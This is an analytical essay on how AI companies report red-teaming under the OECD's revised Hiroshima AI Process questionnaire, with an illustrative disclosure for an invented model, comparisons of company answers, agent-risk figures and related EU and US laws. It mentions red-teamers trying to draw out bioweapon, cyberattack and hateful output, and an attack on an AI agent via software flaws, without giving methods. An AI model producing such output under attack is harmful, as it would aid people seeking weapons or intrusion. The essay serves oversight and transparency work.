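> We red-teamed our latest model, Juniper 2, in January and again in March, before its release in April. Five of our security staff and six outsiders (four from a security firm and two biologists) worked 400 hours in total, posing as both ordinary users and skilled attackers. We chose and paid the outsiders. They had versions with and without safety filters and may publish their findings once we have removed any attack instructions. The testers tried to make the model help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, leak personal data, and produce hateful content. We did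 not test for other weapons or self-replication because we had no specialists in those areas. In January, 36 of 600 attempts against the filtered version produced seriously harmful output, mostly hateful content. We postponed the release by three weeks, retrained the model and changed a filter. In March, 5 of 600 new attempts succeeded, none involving weapons. Our chief executive accepted the remaining risk. We are withholding the prompts and have given the biological findings to our national AI safety institute.

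The second answer covers all six points of the checklist in fewer than 200 words. It also comes close to what red-teamers want from a report. For *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 red-teamers, who agreed on four essentials: the threat model (what sort of attacker the testers imagined), details of the method, the harms that the testers provoked, and information that helps reduce those harms. The answer's phrase about ordinary users and skilled attackers covers the threat model, which isn't on the six-point checklist.

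The word "new" is important in the sentence about the March attempts. If the testers had repeated the same 600 prompts, the developer could have trained the model to refuse exactly those, and the success rate would have fallen without the model becoming much safer.

The answer is specific enough for a reader to question and an auditor to check, but a sceptical reader could still object to parts of it. The developer decided what counted as "seriously harmful", and it could use its right to remove attack instructions as an excuse to remove embarrassing findings. The March attempts might also have been easier than those in January.

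## The revised questionnaire and the 31 reports of 2026

Critics found the first round of reports vague and hard to compare. The OECD made the reports easier to compare in version 2.0 of the questionnaire, where companies tick one box for red-teaming by their own staff and another for red-teaming by independent outsiders. But the OECD no longer asks companies to describe how they do the red-teaming.

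### Ticks beside free text

The OECD tested the new form with organisations from seven countries before launching it on 28 May (OECD, 2026). According to IT Brief Australia, a trade publication, Microsoft contributed to the informal task force that developed the form. Microsoft therefore helped to write questions that it later answered, as at least one company had in 2024.

The questionnaire's seven section headings are unchanged, but some of the questions under them are different, as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications warns in its guide for new participants. The ministry based its advice on common features and good practices in the 2025 reports, so some of the vague phrases in those reports may well turn up again.

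Version 1 had 39 questions. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions and more than 40 lettered follow-ups, so it is simpler mainly because tick boxes replace some written answers. The OECD also invites organisations to estimate the staff time and money they spend on compliance. That question is optional, but the answers could show whether small firms struggle with the work.

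Organisations begin by stating whether they are model developers, application developers (who build products on a model), deployers (who put AI applications to use) or several of these. The OECD recommends which roles should answer each question. For example, it recommends the question on secure testing for both kinds of developer but not for deployers. A transport company that only uses a chatbot can therefore take part without answering questions meant for developers.

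*Inside AI risk management*, a paper by OECD staff, explains that the questionnaire combines ticks and text so that readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how they carry it out. This works well for some subjects, such as incident reporting, where text boxes follow the ticks, but the tick boxes for red-teaming have no text box of their own.

### What the OECD now asks about red-teaming

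Question 2 covers the practices an organisation uses, "both before and after deployment", to find and evaluate vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse. Its 18 main boxes include one for "Internal red teaming" and another for "Independent third-party red teaming". The OECD had similar separate boxes in its 2024 draft but left them out of version 1. It also asks whether any national AI safety or security institute is involved.

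The main benefit is that readers can learn something from an empty box. In 2025, a company that didn't mention outside testers might have had none or might not have thought to mention them. Now the company has seen the box and left it empty. Maple Lantern, an invented company that makes a pharmacy chatbot, could still tick the first box if its founder spent one afternoon attacking the product, but it couldn't honestly tick the second, and a buyer would see that at once.

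A ticked box is also a more definite claim than a sentence about "rigorous" testing. If a former employee reveals that no outsider attacked the product, the OECD has clear grounds for removing the company from its page. The OECD won't discover this itself, since it still doesn't check what organisations write.

The table shows how both versions deal with the six-point checklist.

| Question | Version 1 | Version 2.0 | What an organisation can still leave out |
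|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | 1c and 1f, in free text | Question 2: separate boxes for internal and independent third-party red-teaming, and a question on government institutes | Names, numbers and expertise |
| How independent are they? | Only the word "independent" in 1f | Only the word "independent" beside the box | Who chose and paid them, what access they had and who controls publication |
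| When do they test? | 2c, but only for secure environments | Question 2 combines the periods before and after deployment; question 7 has a row for each stage of a system's life | Which tests took place before release |
| For which risks? | No question | Question 1 names weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy as examples of dangerous capabilities | Which of these the red team examined |
| With what results? | 3a.iii, on the contents of public documents | 15.A: a box for a published summary of results, with a request for links | The results themselves |
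| What did the developer decide? | 2b, on how tests inform action | 2.A, on who decides about deployment and on what evidence | Any particular decision |

Question 2.A is the best new question. It has a free text box and covers who has the authority to deploy a system, what evidence they need, who must sign off and which safeguards must be in place. The OECD gives independent external testing as one example of such evidence, and asks for the caveats that apply to the test results. Version 1 had no question about who decides. A good answer would have to mention, for example, whether executives can overrule a safety committee. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to do that. But 2.A covers only the procedure, and the OECD has dropped 2b, which invited companies to describe a case in which a test changed something.

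Question 15.A is a smaller improvement. Organisations that publish documentation tick the kinds of information it contains, and one option is a "Summary of results from red-teaming and other testing". In 2025 the OECD wrote "red-teaming or other testing", so benchmark scores were enough. Read literally, the new wording requires both. The OECD also asks for links to the published information, so readers can check whether it includes red-teaming results. However, the option covers only a summary, which can be as short as one sentence.

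Question 4, on rewards for people who report flaws, has a box for disclosure programmes with "safe harbor/liability protection". Longpre and Appel wanted similar protection for researchers who test a product without a contract. The G7 code doesn't mention such protection, so the questionnaire goes further than the code on this point.

The greatest loss is the request in question 1c to "describe how" the organisation conducts testing. Companies can still do so in their general account of risk management (7A) or in an optional comment field, but they are not asked to. A tick is shorter than the boilerplate some companies wrote in 2025 and about as informative, but companies that wrote something useful now have less reason to do so again.

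### The wrong definition

The G7 never defined red-teaming, but the OECD now does in a footnote to the box for internal red-teaming. The OECD attributes its definition to the Trade and Technology Council, a forum of the EU and the United States. In this definition, red-teamers imitate an adversary's attack "against an enterprise's security posture".

That is the older, cybersecurity sense of red-teaming. On a literal reading, a company can tick the box if hackers on its staff have tried to break into the office network, even if nobody has attacked its chatbot. A biologist's attempt to get a model to explain how to culture a pathogen would fall outside the definition, because it doesn't test the security of an enterprise.

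This is a practical problem, because SoftBank and OpenAI both used the term in 2025 for attacks on their own corporate systems. Readers could tell from the text that these weren't tests of a model, but a ticked box doesn't show what was tested.

The boxes also overlap. Question 2 has another box for "adversarial testing to detect technical vulnerabilities" and one for structured ways of exploring a model's behaviour, while 11.B lists red-teaming as an example of security testing. A company could tick four boxes for one exercise, so the number of ticks is a poor measure of how much it tests. The OECD could fix most of this with a footnote that covers attacks on the model as well as on the company.

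### Four answers from 2025 in the new format

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft filed again, and the OECD published their new reports on 2 October 2026. The companies' 2025 answers on testing would have been treated very differently under the revised form.

Anthropic had answered 1c with "Please see the 'Internal and External Risk Assessments' section of our Transparency Hub". Under version 2.0, the company has to tick boxes in the report itself, instead of giving a link, to show whether it uses internal red teams, outside ones or both. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the Hub page, says only that the company "may employ" both, whereas a tick means that the company does use them.

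Microsoft had written that it "leverages independent external expertise in conducting tests in multiple ways". Some of these outside experts wrote prompts or helped with translation. Version 2.0 separates red-teaming from such help, so Microsoft would have to decide whether any of its outside experts do red-teaming.

Google had mentioned "domain experts and a government body" without naming the body. An answer to the new question on government institutes would show whether that body belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes, but would not identify the body or the model it tested.

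OpenAI would lose the most from the tick boxes in version 2.0. In 2025 it wrote that "before launching GPT-4o we worked with more than 100 external red teamers", and described their countries, languages and access. It would now tick the same box as a company that had hired a single consultant. OpenAI could repeat the details elsewhere in the form, but a reader who compares companies only by their ticks would no longer see that it had said more than the others.

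Other documents from 2026 include details that a ticked box on the OECD questionnaire can leave out. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, which are different things. Microsoft's *2026 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) covers an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents, according to IT Brief Australia. The alliance is meant to broaden research into priority risks, and it would give Microsoft a good answer to the G7's request for "diverse" testing. But a company that worked with only one security firm would tick the same box.

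Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, filed for the first time in 2026. Its earlier safety framework (Cohere, 2025) lists "internal and third-party vulnerability testing" alongside evaluations, benchmarks and "customer-led testing". The vulnerability testing corresponds roughly to the two red-teaming boxes, but customer-led testing has no box in question 2, so Cohere would have to enter it under "Other". This is a gap in the form, because many application developers depend on their customers to find faults.

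### Agents

The OECD didn't mention AI agents in version 1 of the questionnaire. In version 2.0 it asks whether organisations have special practices for finding the risks of agents, whether they assess what happens when several agents interact, and which controls they use. The choices include limits on an agent's tools, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring and logs. Organisations can also tick "Not currently implemented". Adding that option to the red-teaming question would make it as easy for organisations to report that they don't red-team as to report that they do.

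The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, a 1 December 2026 post by Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi, gives the first figures from these answers. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Some have a few internal research agents, while others have added agent features across thousands of product releases.

| Of the 26 organisations with agents | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Report specific practices to identify agents' risks | 20 | 77% |
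| Describe how their risk management covers agents over a system's life | 16 | 62% |
| Describe assessing the whole system, not only the model | 8 | 31% |

The whole system includes the agent's tools, the data and memory it can reach, the other systems it connects to and the work it supports. Much of the danger from an agent comes from these parts. The American institute's attack on ChatGPT Agent, for example, relied partly on software vulnerabilities that a test of the model alone would have missed. System-level assessment doesn't require a large staff, since one of the eight organisations has fewer than ten employees and checks each AI tool for "what it could do without human action".

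The drop from 20 to 8 probably exaggerates the difference between what organisations do and what they should do. Question 2 has a box for agent-specific practices but none for assessing the whole system, so an organisation was counted among the eight only if it wrote about doing so. Some of the other 18 may have done the same work but described it in general terms. The six organisations that have agents but report no specific way of identifying the agents' risks are more worrying, because they only had to tick a box to report one.

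All three figures concern risk assessment, which can be done with only a meeting and a diagram, so they don't show how many organisations had anyone attack their agents. Percentages from 2026 are also hard to compare with those from 2025 because the group of organisations has changed. If a larger share reported red-teaming, the cause could be new practices, a new tick-box or new participants.

### Who came back and who didn't

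Sixteen of the 25 organisations in the first round filed again in time for the second, and 15 others also filed. The OECD published all 31 reports on the same day, so none could copy another's new answers. The table shows the position on 30 November 2026.

| Group | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Returned (16) | Anthropic, Data Privacy and AI, Fayston Preparatory School, Fujitsu, Google, Hitachi, Infosys, KDDI, MGOIT, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Rakuten, Salesforce, TELUS |
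| New (15) | Artefact, Cohere, Criteo, EuroAIGuard Conseil, Excelya, Felaris Global, Jus Mundi, Karavela, League, Malt, OneTreck, OpenText, RATP, Ubie, Zaion |
| Not returned (9) | ABEJA, AI21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital, West Lake |
| Filed in November, after the second round (4) | By My Side Labs, Cognisant, Odysai, SUHUL |

Nine of the 15 newcomers are French, while no French organisation filed in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch, which probably explains most of the increase. No organisation from Italy or the United Kingdom filed in either round, although Italy's presidency oversaw the questionnaire's creation and Britain has one of the most active government testing institutes.

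The newcomers also do different work. RATP runs the Paris metro, Jus Mundi offers legal research, Malt is a marketplace for freelancers and Criteo sells online advertising. Cohere is the best-known developer of large language models among them. The OECD got the broader group it wanted, but most of the new reports will contain little about how developers test the most advanced systems.

The missing reports from Amazon and SoftBank are the greatest loss of information about red-teaming. Amazon had named two outside evaluators, and SoftBank had given the most specific account among the Japanese companies. Both had pledged in May 2026 to complete the new form, as had ABEJA, KYP.ai and Preferred Networks. The pledges were a weak guide to who would report. The OECD announced more than 50 at the launch, and about 20 of those organisations had filed by the end of November. Several companies that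 weren't on the list, including Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi, also filed.

Some of the missing reports may still arrive, since the OECD will now include those it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis, according to *Inside AI risk management*. At the end of November, Amazon's last report was only 13 months old. Six of the other organisations had not submitted a new report for at least 18 months, but all six were still listed.

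Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, which all train large models, appear in neither round, although Mistral pledged in May to report under version 2.0. Meta and Mistral are among the best-known publishers of models with downloadable weights. Others can remove the safeguards from such models, so testing them before release is especially important.

### Where outside testing has legal force

The G7's call for independent external testing is not binding, but the European Union and three American states have passed binding rules for some of the same companies. These rules differ in whether they require outside testing of a model, an audit, or only a published account of what the developer did.

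The EU comes closest to requiring outside testing. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, though their own staff may do it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which helps companies comply with the Act, is stricter. Signatories commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such a model in addition to their own tests, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or they searched early for a suitable evaluator and found none. Companies needn't sign, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025. Mistral signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the commitment on outside evaluators. Mistral and xAI have never reported to the OECD, but both have accepted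 a firmer commitment on outside testing than the G7's.

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their approach to using outside assessors. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. A developer that used no outsiders could still comply, but it would have to disclose that, which the OECD did not require in 2025.

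New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on disclosure. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The auditors needn't red-team a model themselves, but they could establish whether the developer's testing took place at all, which readers of an OECD report can't do.

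Companies have begun to organise their safety documents around these laws. The table of contents of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The EU's code of practice singles out the same four risks, whereas the G7's list has seven. Another heading, "Critical safety incident", is a term from the American state laws, and there is also a section on input from external experts. A company that has to prepare such material for regulators can reuse it for the OECD with little extra work.

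### What a voluntary report still adds

The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, a guest post by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, makes the same point about reuse. In June 2026, CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, compared the new questionnaire with the AI Act and its code of practice. It found that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those, or about 46% of all the questions, have strong or partial alignment. The overlap is useful, but a company can't simply copy its EU paperwork into the form.

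Ségerie and Salter point out that the OECD's questionnaire, unlike the EU's rules, is voluntary and public. Under the EU code, a company sends its full report on a model to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may get only a summary. Customers and researchers could use an OECD report to learn some of what the regulator already knows. A company could easily state there which outsiders had tested its model, since it would have had to document this for the AI Office anyway.

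The questionnaire now adds little about red-teaming at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. California requires a summary of results for each new frontier model, while the OECD asks only whether a summary exists and where to find it. The California summary covers catastrophic risks, so the OECD report can still be useful on bias, privacy and other everyday harms if the company chooses to write about them.

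The questionnaire is more valuable for organisations that these laws don't reach. The state laws target a few very large developers, and the strictest EU provisions apply only to the most capable models. A Japanese telecoms company with its own small language model, or a French firm that builds an assistant on another company's model, may have no legal duty to tell the public anything about its red-teaming. Its OECD report, which has separate boxes for internal and external testers, may then be the only public account of that work.

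California's law may also make some false answers to the voluntary questionnaire punishable. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. The ban doesn't seem to be limited to the documents that the law requires. If a large developer falsely ticked the box for independent third-party red-teaming, and the claim concerned such risks, the state could in principle seek a penalty of up to $1 million, while the OECD could only remove the company from its page.
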